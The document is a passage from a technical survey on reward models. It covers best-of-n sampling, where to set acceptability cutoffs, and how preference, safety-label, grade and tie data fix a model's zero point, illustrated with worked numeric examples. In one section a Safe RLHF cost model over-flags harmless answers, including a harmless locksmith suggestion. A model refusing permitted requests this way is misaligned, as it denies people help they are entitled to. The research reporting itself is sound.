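Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n). With few candidates the means matter most, but with many the standard deviations decide. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-n first improves and later deteriorates. The two maxima meet at about

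n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The value of n* is very sensitive to the spread of the incorrect answers' scores. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, then n* is about 23. If the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000, far more than anyone would sample. The formula also ignores how rare correct answers are. When there are only a few correct answers among many incorrect ones, the best incorrect answer starts to outscore the best correct one at a smaller n.

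A per-prompt shift leaves n* unchanged, so this deterioration doesn't depend on the zero point either. Yano and colleagues used six public reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers usually had a higher average score, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance, a combination that makes large n harmful.

Iyengar analyses a rule closer to Rho and Lee's, in which a checker accepts or rejects each candidate and the system submits a random accepted one, or nothing if there are none. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted for any reason with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The chance of submitting a correct answer is

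(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts anything at all, and approaches 1 as n grows. The first is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which more samples can't improve. With t = 0.9, f = 0.05 and n = 32, the outcomes are:

| Share of candidates that are correct | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
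| 30% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 1% | 13% | 72% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% | 81% | 19% |

The last row is the earlier example with 32 bad candidates. The checker works well on ordinary prompts, but on hard ones it accepts mostly wrong answers because nearly all the candidates are wrong. If the system submits the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one, the limit becomes the share of correct answers among the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower.

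Iyengar's measurements also show that a cutoff suits only the language model on which the developer set it. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter language model passed a fixed cutoff more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the cutoff for each language model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19. A developer who uses Rho and Lee's guardrail would likewise have to recalibrate it whenever they change the language model.

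Some researchers change how the system selects the winner. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that plain best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate if the developer tunes n. It also proposes a variant that stays closer to what the language model usually writes, so it doesn't deteriorate as n grows. For models that control robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a rule that picks a candidate at random but favours high scores. With 75 candidates, the rule helped modestly. Such methods can avoid an overrated candidate when there is a better one, but they can't produce an acceptable response when every candidate is unacceptable.

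### What best-of-n benchmarks leave out

Standard tests of best-of-n give little credit for recognising an all-bad set. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that excludes such sets. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question from four language models and checked them automatically. They discarded every question where a model's 32 answers were all wrong or all right, since no reward model could then choose better than another. With some exceptions, they also discarded questions where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, so a question usually needs at least four correct answers out of 32 to stay in.

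That makes sense for a test of ranking, but it removes the cases in which a system should withhold its answer. One of the benchmark's measures is how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but before computing it, Frick and colleagues rescale each question's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes any per-prompt shift, so a reward model with a good zero point does no better on the measure for having one. If every answer to a question were bad, the least bad would still get a 1.

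To test abstention, a benchmark would have to include the all-bad questions and report wrong answers separately from withheld ones. Iyengar's success rate counts both as failures, so abstaining never raises the score on an all-bad question, and it lowers the score whenever the checker rejects a correct answer. In a test where an AI agent made one attempt to fix each software bug, withholding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The cutoff might have improved the score under a measure that penalised wrong answers more than withheld ones.

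### Stopping rules that rescale each prompt's scores

Many methods stop sampling early without a zero point, because they stop based on whether another sample is worth the compute, not on whether the best response so far is acceptable. *BEACON* (2025), for example, updates its estimate of a prompt's score distribution as responses arrive, and stops when the expected gain from another sample no longer justifies the compute. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change that gain.

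Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, reject fixed cutoffs because the typical score varies so much between prompts. They estimate the 99th percentile of each prompt's own scores, κ, and convert a score r into an "acceptance rate":

acceptance rate = min(2e^r / (e^r + e^κ), 1).

A response at the 99th percentile gets an acceptance rate of 1, and one that scores ln 3 lower gets 0.5. At the stricter targets, stopping by this measure took 15 to 35% fewer samples than ordinary best-of-n to reach the same acceptance rates, in tests across two sets of 100 prompts, four language models and two reward models.

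The name "acceptance rate" is misleading for hard prompts. A per-prompt shift moves r and κ together, so the acceptance rate compares a response only with others that the same language model would write to the same prompt. If every answer about Singapore is wrong, the top 1% of them still count as fully accepted.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) converts scores to percentiles directly. Its system draws one batch, then decides whether to draw a second by weighing the expected improvement in percentile against the number of extra responses and the likely delay, which it estimates from how long the first batch took. On average, the best of n responses sits at the n/(n + 1) quantile of the prompt's distribution, which is about the 94th percentile for n = 16. This is true even when all 16 answers are wrong, so a high percentile can't justify releasing an answer.

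Yano and colleagues' stopping rule needs no correctness labels either. After at least 32 samples, it fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops once n exceeds the estimated n*, provided the lower-scoring group has the larger spread. With the reward model that deteriorated most often, the rule saved samples and improved accuracy on the problems where large n did harm. But it always fits two groups, so on a prompt with only wrong answers it would treat the higher-scoring group as correct.

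The best number of samples, n, can also differ between prompts. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a condition under which the winner's expected quality rises to a single peak, after which further samples never help. But if easy prompts peak early and hard ones peak late, the average over all prompts may have several turning points, and any single n will be a poor choice for some prompts.

A rule can adapt to each prompt and still use an absolute standard. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) estimates each question's probability of success and uses it to decide how many answers to sample. Unlike a percentile, this probability can be low for every answer to a question. But it is useful only if it is calibrated. The reward model's raw scores fell in such a narrow range that they were no use for deciding when to stop.

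## Which extra labels tell the model where acceptable begins?

A vote between two responses to the same prompt gives a reward model information only about the difference between their scores. To learn where acceptable responses begin, the model also has to learn how scores for different prompts relate to each other and where the zero point lies on their common scale. Annotators can supply many kinds of extra labels, from "much better" to a corrected answer, but only some help with either of these. A quick way to check a label is to add a constant to all the scores for one prompt. If the training loss doesn't change, the label carries no information about the level of that prompt's scores.

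### Labels that only refine the gap

Annotators often record how much better the winner is. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta used four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", to train the reward models for its open chatbot. The margin loss, which Wang and colleagues later tried on HelpSteer2, was −log σ(gap − m), with m ranging from 3 for the strongest preference to 0 for the weakest. With the margin, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest.

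The margins also drove the scores into two clumps, one high and one low. The loss still depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair, so it pushes the winner of a bad pair toward the upper clump as much as the winner of a good one. The clumps therefore may not separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

Later work replaced the hand-picked margins with better statistics. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that nobody had derived the margins from a model of how people grade their preferences. They let the reward model learn a set of thresholds ζ that divide the possible gaps into grades:

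P(grade k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − gap).

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the five grades run from "much worse" through "about equal" to "much better". "10pm" and "8pm" are both wrong times for Singapore, and the usual gap between them is 1.10. For that gap, the formula gives probabilities of 29% for "much better", 36% for "slightly better" and 19% for "about equal". On held-out data, the model's predicted grade was within one step of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

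A learned threshold of 2 is a cutoff for the gap between two responses' scores, so it doesn't mark where good responses begin. Adding 3 to both Singapore scores changes none of the probabilities. Afsharrad and colleagues also describe an older method that turns each grade into a made-up vote share, such as 75% for a mild preference. The best-fitting gap for a single label is then finite (ln 3 for 75%) instead of growing without limit, but adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores still doesn't affect the fit.

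An annotator can also correct the better of two bad responses, for example by changing "10pm" to "5am the next day". This has the same effect as adding the right answer as a third response. If the vote is 19 to 1 for the corrected answer, the reward model scores "10pm" 2.94 below it, but the vote doesn't show where acceptable responses begin.

Suppose a developer tries to get around this by fixing the score of every edited response at 3. This determines the shift for each prompt, and "10pm" gets 0.06. A decent poem that loses 19 to 1 to an edited, superb version of itself also gets 0.06. Each score now measures a response's distance from the best available answer, but the distance at which a response stops being acceptable differs from prompt to prompt.

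### Comparing responses to different prompts

A comparison can also link two prompts, because the two responses don't have to answer the same one. Sun and colleagues point this out and argue on theoretical grounds that comparisons across prompts are better.

Imagine asking annotators which of two responses serves its own prompt better: "10pm" for the Singapore question, or the plainer of the two correct explanations of photosynthesis. If 19 of 20 choose the explanation, it has to score 2.94 more than "10pm". Write a for the score of "10pm". All four scores then follow:

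| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Fuller explanation | a + 4.04 |
| Plainer explanation | a + 2.94 |
| "10pm" | a |
| "8pm" | a − 1.10 |

In the earlier filtering example, the model scored "10pm" at 2.0 and the plainer explanation at −0.3. The new votes penalize those scores, which have an average loss of 2.28 per cross-prompt vote, compared with 0.20 for the best fit.

The constant a remains free, since adding 5 to every score for every prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. Sun and colleagues' guarantee for neural reward models has the same limit, because training can recover the true reward only up to an additive constant. But one unknown constant is much easier to handle than one per prompt, because a developer could label a modest sample of responses as acceptable or not and choose a single cutoff. If each response had its own adjustable score, 1,000 prompts with one pair each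 would have 1,000 free shifts, and reducing them to one would take at least 999 cross-prompt comparisons. A network that shares weights between prompts should need fewer, though how many depends on what it can generalise.

The method relies on annotators being able to compare responses to different prompts, but two people may weigh a correct date and a mediocre poem differently. Even if everyone agreed on a common scale of quality, a medical answer might need a higher score than a birthday poem to be acceptable, in which case no single cutoff would suit both. Rho and Lee's outside option, which lets annotators reject both responses, allows for this because each prompt has its own standard.

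### A safety label for every response

The most direct solution is to label each response as acceptable or not. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this for harmful content. It trained one model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm, with higher scores for more harmful responses. Its annotation method came from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset by an overlapping team. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses by harmfulness, including pairs where both were unsafe.

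Write C⁺ for the cost of the more harmful response and C⁻ for the other. Let s be +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(C⁺ − C⁻) − log σ(s⁺C⁺) − log σ(s⁻C⁻).

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, applied to harm. The other two terms have the same form if we imagine a borderline response whose cost is exactly 0. An "unsafe" label then counts as a comparison in which the labeled response was judged more harmful than the borderline one, and a "safe" label counts as one in which it was judged less harmful. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because the formula uses only its cost.

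Take a prompt that asks how to get into a neighbour's flat unnoticed. One response explains how to defeat the lock, and the other merely suggests trying the windows. Both are unsafe, and the first is worse. Here is the loss for three placements with the same gap:

| Costs | Comparison | Label of the first | Label of the second | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
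| −1.0 and −2.1 | 0.29 | 1.31 | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 4.0 and 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Lowering the costs of two unsafe responses by 3 puts both on the safe side of zero and raises the loss fivefold. A loss based only on comparisons would not change.

In the last row, raising both costs by 2 lowers the loss, and raising them further would lower it more. When both responses carry the same label, the labels determine which side of zero the pair belongs on but not how far from it. Something else has to keep that distance finite, such as annotators who disagree about a response, similar responses with the opposite label, or stopping training early.

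This matters because Dai and colleagues trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit near zero. This rule needs a zero point, but it also depends on how far each cost is from zero. If three responses have costs of −2 and one has a cost of 3, the average is −0.75, which is well below zero even though one response in four is unsafe.

Dai and colleagues' cost model learned the boundary between safe and unsafe responses better than it learned the ranking. They trained it on data from all three rounds of their data collection and training. On held-out data, it classified 85.8% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe but ranked only 70.4% of pairs correctly. The cost model from the first round had classified 95.6% of responses correctly. In the second round, the researchers began adding prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses, and the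 next model classified 84.5% correctly. Annotators agreed on which response was safer only 66.5% of the time. Dai and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for pairs of two unsafe responses.

They also tried using a plain safety classifier, trained without comparisons, as the cost, but it was much less effective at making the language model harmless. This is probably because a recipe for poison and a rude joke both get the label "unsafe", so training does little to make the classifier score one above the other. Comparisons indicate which of two unacceptable responses is better, so they can guide improvement even when every response is still unacceptable.

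### Does the ranking push harmless responses over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that mixing comparisons with labels on individual responses is a mistake. When annotators compare two harmless responses, they must still name one as more harmful, and training raises that response's cost. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of labels, since k responses have k labels but k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Pandit and colleagues conclude that, with enough comparisons, a harmless response ends up with a positive cost and counts as unsafe.

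Their example holds the cost of a very safe response at −0.9 and asks where a slightly less safe one will settle. Five responses make ten pairs, so they weigh two comparisons against each safety label. The cost C of the second response then satisfies

σ(C) = 2σ(−0.9 − C),

which gives roughly 0.1, just on the unsafe side.

In the Safe RLHF loss, however, each pair contributes one comparison and the labels of both its responses, so a response that appears in ten pairs has its label counted ten times. The 2 in the equation therefore becomes 1, and the solution is C = −0.45. The comparison has moved the response only halfway to the boundary.

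The same reasoning covers any number of harmless responses, provided annotators never rank one as more harmful than an unsafe response. If the harmless response with the highest cost has a cost C above zero, its own label pulls C down in each of its pairs with a strength of σ(C), which is more than a half. A comparison with another harmless response can pull C up with a strength of at most a half, because the other response costs no more. Training therefore lowers C until it is no longer positive. So Pandit and colleagues are right that the comparison forces a higher cost on one of two harmless responses, but that cost need not be high enough to mark the response as unsafe. Their warning would apply if a developer counted each response's label only once, instead of once per pair. It could also apply to a real network, where scores share weights and training can't adjust each one freely.

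Their measurements are harder to dismiss than their example. They trained a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons, and set it against the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses that the Safe RLHF language model had written:

| | Passed as safe | Safe according to human experts | Share of passes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |
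| Safe RLHF cost model | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |

When the cost model passed a response, it was right as often as the classifier. But there were at least 714 safe responses, and it passed at most 12% of them. One response it flagged merely told a novelist that nobody can pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. On XSTest, a benchmark with many innocent prompts that sound dangerous, the cost model's verdicts matched the correct ones far less often than the human experts' did.

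Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons and an oversensitivity to alarming words. Their experiment can't separate these causes from others, because the two models also had different training data. The classifier was trained on examples much like the test prompts, including harmless responses containing alarming words. A fairer test would train two models on the same data, one with the comparison term and one without. The result does show that a zero point learned from labels can be badly placed on new kinds of prompt, even for a model that classified about 86% of responses correctly on its own test data.

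### The added safety loss in Llama 2

In a controlled experiment in 2023, Meta added safety labels to a model that already learned from comparisons. Touvron and colleagues had annotators write prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour, choose the safer of two responses, and record whether each response was safe. They excluded pairs in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe. Of the remaining pairs, both responses were unsafe in 35%, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Because the prompts were designed to draw out unsafe responses, the 35% doesn't show how common pairs of two unacceptable responses are in ordinary data, but it does show how common they can become in safety work.

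They trained the safety reward model with and without an extra loss that teaches it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Here a high score means safe:

| | Without the safety loss | With the safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly, only the preferred response safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
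| Unsafe responses that score below the cutoff | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The cutoff was a raw score of 0, which the logistic function maps to 0.5. The extra labels had a large effect at the cutoff but hardly any on the ranking of two unsafe responses. This fits the algebra, because when two responses are labelled unsafe, their labels push both scores the same way, and only the comparison distinguishes them.

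The safety loss may not have taught the model where acceptable begins, even though the model trained with it catches more unsafe responses at a fixed cutoff. The plain model's zero was arbitrary, and lowering all its scores by one constant would also put more unsafe responses below the cutoff. If those responses' scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations would be enough to raise the share caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. More safe responses would fall below the cutoff too. Ruling out this explanation requires the precision (the share of flagged responses that are unsafe), which Touvron and colleagues don't report for either version.

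Adding a constant to every score can't change any ranking, so the gains in ranking are evidence against a pure shift. The evidence is weak because gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points, reported without error bars, could be noise.

The cutoff that Meta used in reinforcement learning is better evidence. Touvron and colleagues had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and they used the safety score whenever it fell below 0.15 or the prompt was risky. At that cutoff, the safety model had a precision of 0.89 and caught 55% of unsafe responses. If the test data had the same mix as the training data, 44 of every 100 responses were unsafe, and the model would have flagged about 24 of them, along with only 3 of the 56 safe ones. The model had therefore learned a difference between safe and unsafe responses that held across many prompts.

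Even so, there is no matching figure for the model without the safety loss, which might have separated the groups nearly as well with its own cutoff. Comparing the two versions at equal precision would have shown whether it could.

### Grades for single responses

Dai et al. and Touvron et al. used models that are long out of date and a single boundary between safe and unsafe. Two reward models from 2026 use more than two levels and cover general quality as well as safety.

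*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses grades for individual responses instead of pairs. The researchers took conversations between people and chatbots and inferred from each user's next message what the user thought of the previous response. A language model sorted the messages into explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, which became grades 1 to 4. Most follow-up messages contained no sign of the user's opinion, so the researchers left them out, and 186,000 graded responses remained.

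For each response, the reward model estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these three probabilities, and the loss is the sum of the errors of the three yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a user writes back that 10pm is the wrong time, so "10pm" gets grade 2. If the model's probabilities are 90%, 20% and 5%, the score is 2.15 and the loss is 0.38.

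Shifting the level up by adding 3 to the raw value behind each probability raises the loss to 2.52. Subtracting 3 instead raises it to 1.19. A middle grade therefore keeps the response's level from drifting either up or down, which the "unsafe" labels in the burglary example couldn't do. Two wrong answers that both get grade 2 would end up near the same level, whichever one people prefer.

These grades also have a natural boundary, where the chance of a grade above 2, meaning a positive reaction, passes one half. A cutoff at the score's midpoint of 2.5 isn't quite equivalent. If the chances of exceeding grades 1, 2 and 3 are 100%, 45% and 40%, the score is 2.85, even though a negative reaction is more likely than a positive one.

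Peng and colleagues used 948 held-out responses to test whether scores are comparable across prompts, meaning that a response that pleased its user outscores one that didn't, even when the two answer different prompts. Their model ranked such pairs correctly significantly more often than models trained on preference pairs did. The result supports absolute grades, with two reservations. First, the test labels came from the same source and sorting procedure as their model's training data, which the other models had never seen. Second, the measure depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them would leave it unchanged, and it therefore can't show whether the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses is in the right place.

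The boundary was sensitive to very few labels. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers had a language model find and correct about 572 such complaints, 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the model learned to penalize refusals. Its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. Grades can set a zero point, but that point reflects the graders' standards, and users' satisfaction doesn't always match whether a response is acceptable.

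*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the pairs and adds a grade to each response. Its reward model gives every response a probability for each whole number from 1 to 9. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a number drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's.

A scale with fixed ends doesn't solve the problem without further labels. If the model is certain that "10pm" deserves a 3 and "8pm" a 2, it predicts the vote perfectly, but it would do equally well with a 9 and an 8. The paper's analysis finds that training steadily pushes the winner towards 9 and the loser towards 1, so a wrong answer that wins its pair would move to the top of the scale.

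The grades prevent this. The researchers label each response bad, normal or good, and assign scores of 1 to 3 to bad responses, 4 to 6 to normal ones and 7 to 9 to good ones. For a pair of bad responses, the training objective counts only the outcomes in which both scores are between 1 and 3 and the winner's is higher. Scores of 3 and 1 fit perfectly, but 9 and 7 get no credit even though they rank the pair correctly. The model can still learn that "10pm" is the better wrong answer, but it is trained to keep both scores between 1 and 3.

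To test whether the scores meant what they were supposed to, the researchers had experts pick 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The model trained without grades already scored most of the good ones above 5 and most of the bad ones below it, another case where the loss doesn't set the level of the scores but training produced a sensible one anyway. Adding grades moved the good responses into the 7 to 9 range and the bad ones into 1 to 3. Clear cases are easier to score, so the test shows little about responses near the boundary.

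A second test has more bearing on pairs of bad responses, because most of its responses were bad. It had 500 role-playing questions with five to ten responses each, and a random pick was bad 68.7% of the time. The researchers trained four models on role-playing data mixed with general preference data, and checked how often the highest-scoring response was normal or good:

| Reward model | Top response not bad | Pairs ranked correctly |
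|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 54.3% | 73.8% |
| Bradley–Terry with margins | 55.7% | 75.3% |
| Numbers from 1 to 9, no grades | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| Numbers from 1 to 9, with grades | 59.3% | 75.8% |

Only the role-playing half of the data had grades, so a developer may not need to grade everything. The gains are modest, and they are in choosing between responses to the same prompt, where the zero point makes no difference. Results were mixed on general benchmarks, where a language model had supplied most of the grades with only light human correction. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 66.1% to 67.3% on questions with checkable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw a similar trade-off when they trained on each prompt's mean rating, with better selection across prompts and slightly worse ranking within them.

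### What each label settles

The table assumes that annotators apply their labels consistently. Prompts are "linked" if a chain of comparisons connects them. A label that fixes the zero point also aligns scores across prompts, at least near the boundary, because all prompts share the same zero point.

| What annotators provide | Gap between two bad responses | Relation between prompts | Zero point |
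|---|---|---|---|
| A forced choice | Yes, with repeated votes | No | No |
| A choice and its strength | Yes, in more detail | No | No |
| A choice and a corrected response | Yes, plus the distance to a better answer | No | No |
| Choices between responses to different prompts | Yes, with repeated votes | Yes, if linked | No, one constant stays free |
| A safe or unsafe label only | No | Near the boundary | Yes |
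| A choice and a safe or unsafe label | Yes | Near the boundary | Yes |
| A choice with the option to reject both | Yes | Relative to each prompt's own standard | Yes |
| A grade or rating for each response | Only if the grades differ | Yes | Yes, if one grade marks the boundary |
| A choice and a grade for each response | Yes, within the range for bad responses | Yes | Yes, if one grade marks the boundary |

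## Should pairs of two unacceptable responses be kept, discarded or recorded as ties?

A rejection of both responses can give a reward model its zero point, but only if the developer trains on it. NVIDIA collects these rejections but discards them. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous language models, appears to count them as ties. Under forced choice, annotators can't reject both responses, so the pair enters the data like any other.

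Recording a rejection of both responses as a tie is the hardest option to defend, because it loses which response was less bad and doesn't record that both were bad. Whether to keep or discard the pair depends mostly on whether annotators who would reject both responses still have a real preference between them.

### What NVIDIA throws away

NVIDIA's annotators can choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) excluded a pair from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the 40,476-pair successor to HelpSteer2, if any of the pair's three to five annotators chose that option. Under this rule, pairs with more annotators are more likely to be discarded. If each annotator independently has a 20% chance of rejecting a pair, the pair is kept 51% of the time with three annotators and 33% with five. Discarding a pair also discards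 the votes of any annotators who did pick a winner.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues describe a milder rule that excludes the "Neither" labels themselves. Rejections and skipped tasks left fewer than 10% of samples with under three usable labels. That figure doesn't show how many pairs at least one annotator rejected, because a pair with five annotators can lose two labels and still have three.

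NVIDIA also excludes pairs whose average preference rounds to zero, which were 22% of HelpSteer2, because it considers those labels unreliable. This can distort the fitted gaps because it selects pairs by the outcome of the vote. Suppose three annotators each prefer "10pm" to "8pm" with probability 3/4, and every preference is slight. A two-to-one split averages one third, which rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded. Only unanimous votes remain, and they favour 10pm by 27 to 1. Over many such pairs, the fitted gap would be ln 27 ≈ 3.30 instead of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

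### How often people reject both responses

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.0% of the time and "tie" 18.7% of the time. Arena users write their own prompts, so the 17% reflects fairly ordinary use, whereas the prompts in Meta's Llama 2 data, where both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs, were deliberately provocative.

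Rejections did not become rarer as models improved. A typical model from the last month would be expected to beat one from the first month about 78% of the time, yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Voters had become harder to please. When Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same two unchanged models, the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose when they followed individual voters over time.

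This matters if rejections are used as a zero point, because a rejection from 2023 implies a lower standard than one from 2024, and a model trained on both would learn a blend of the two. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Five ways to count the same votes

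In the earlier outside-option example, 36 of 40 annotators rejected both wrong times for Singapore, 4 of 40 rejected both explanations of photosynthesis, and the rest split three to one in each case. The fitted gaps depend on what the developer does with the rejections:

| Treatment of the rejections | Gap, wrong times | Gap, explanations | Zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.10 | 1.10 | No |
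| Count them as ties | 0.10 | 0.97 | No |
| Force a choice, and the rejecters share the others' preference | 1.10 | 1.10 | No |
| Force a choice, and the rejecters guess | 0.10 | 0.97 | No |
| Train on them as an outside option | 1.10 | 1.10 | Yes |

A tie here counts as half a win for each response, so 36 ties turn a vote of 3 to 1 into 21 to 19. People reject both responses most often on the worst pairs, so ties shrink the gap most there. The reward model would then give the two wrong times nearly equal rewards, as if people had no preference between them. Forced guesses from people with no preference have the same effect on average, so a developer who requires a choice from them is unknowingly recording ties.

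### Ties in arenas and in training

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry ratings treat a draw as a simultaneous win and loss, which narrows the gap between the two models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues sort the votes in three arena datasets into wins, losses and draws, and 30 to 40% are draws. Those draws probably include "both are bad" votes, since ties and "both are bad" votes together make up 35.7% of the data that Chen and colleagues used.

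Tang and colleagues tested whether draws should be treated this way. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Skipping the updates for draws improved the Bradley–Terry predictions by 1.1% in relative terms, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of random votes didn't help. Draws also had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were, and were 37% more likely on the very easiest questions, which is consistent with both answers being right. Pairs in which both answers are wrong presumably come from harder questions, and putting both kinds of pair in a single category hides that difference.

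The ratings in that experiment are for whole language models with thousands of votes each, so a few misleading ties do less harm there than in a reward model's training data.

Some training methods give ties a probability of their own. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, add a margin α to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = σ(gap − α), P(B preferred) = σ(−gap − α),

and whatever probability remains goes to a tie. They set α to 0.5. The chance of a tie is then 24% at a gap of 0 and 19% at a gap of 1.10, so a tie label still pulls the gap towards zero. Applied to the 40 votes on Singapore, with the rejections entered as ties, this model gives a gap of 0.07. Every probability depends on the gap alone, so a per-prompt shift changes nothing, and a tie between two terrible responses has the same loss as a tie between two excellent ones.

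Recording pairs as ties makes sense when the responses really are tied. Guo and colleagues trained language models on sets of 20,000 pairs with varying shares of ties, which they defined as pairs with equal quality scores, whether high or low. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, including 17% ties raised their method's accuracy on held-out preferences from 76.8% to 78.5%. Including them lowered the accuracy of ordinary DPO, which requires a winner in every pair, from 77.5% to 76.3%. Results on other tests were mixed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, a Mistral model did best with no ties and a Llama model did best with 20%. Guo and colleagues leave reward models to future work.

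### When discarding leaves the gaps intact

If annotators follow Rho and Lee's outside-option model, discarding the rejections doesn't bias the gaps. Let a annotators choose response A, b choose B and c reject both. Write g for the gap and p₀ for the probability of rejecting both. Since the remaining annotators choose A with probability σ(g), the probability of the votes is proportional to

[σ(g)^a × σ(−g)^b] × [(1 − p₀)^(a+b) × p₀^c].

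The first bracket contains only the gap g and is exactly what the Bradley–Terry loss fits after the rejections are dropped. The second contains only p₀. g and p₀ can vary independently, because each combination of them corresponds to exactly one pair of scores. For example, g = ln 3 and p₀ = 0.9 give scores of −2.48 and −3.58. The rejections therefore carry no information about the gap, and a developer gets the same estimate of it with or without them. Dropping them removes the information about p₀, which fixed the zero point of the scores.

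This result covers only bias. The estimate for Singapore is less precise, because it now rests on 4 votes instead of 40. The standard error of a fitted gap is about √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of votes for each response. That is 1.15 for a vote of 3 to 1, but it would be 0.37 if all 40 annotators had to choose and split in the same ratio, 30 to 10. So under this model, a forced choice is better than discarding for learning which bad response is worse.

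The derivation also assumes that every response has its own adjustable score. In a network with shared weights, the model can learn things from rejections that it can't learn from comparisons. A flaw that both responses share cancels out of the difference between their scores, which is why the model in the earlier politeness example never learned to penalise off-topic responses. Suppose 40 annotators judge two pairs. They vote on a polite and a rude off-topic response exactly as they did on the two wrong times, and on a polite and a plain relevant response exactly as they did on the two explanations. If they apply the same standard to both prompts, the outside-option loss gives politeness a weight of 1.10 and being off-topic a weight of −4.39. Without the rejections, the weight on being off-topic stays at 0. Keeping the rejections would therefore correct the ranking of relevant and off-topic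 responses, even though no annotator compared one with the other.

### When discarding distorts them

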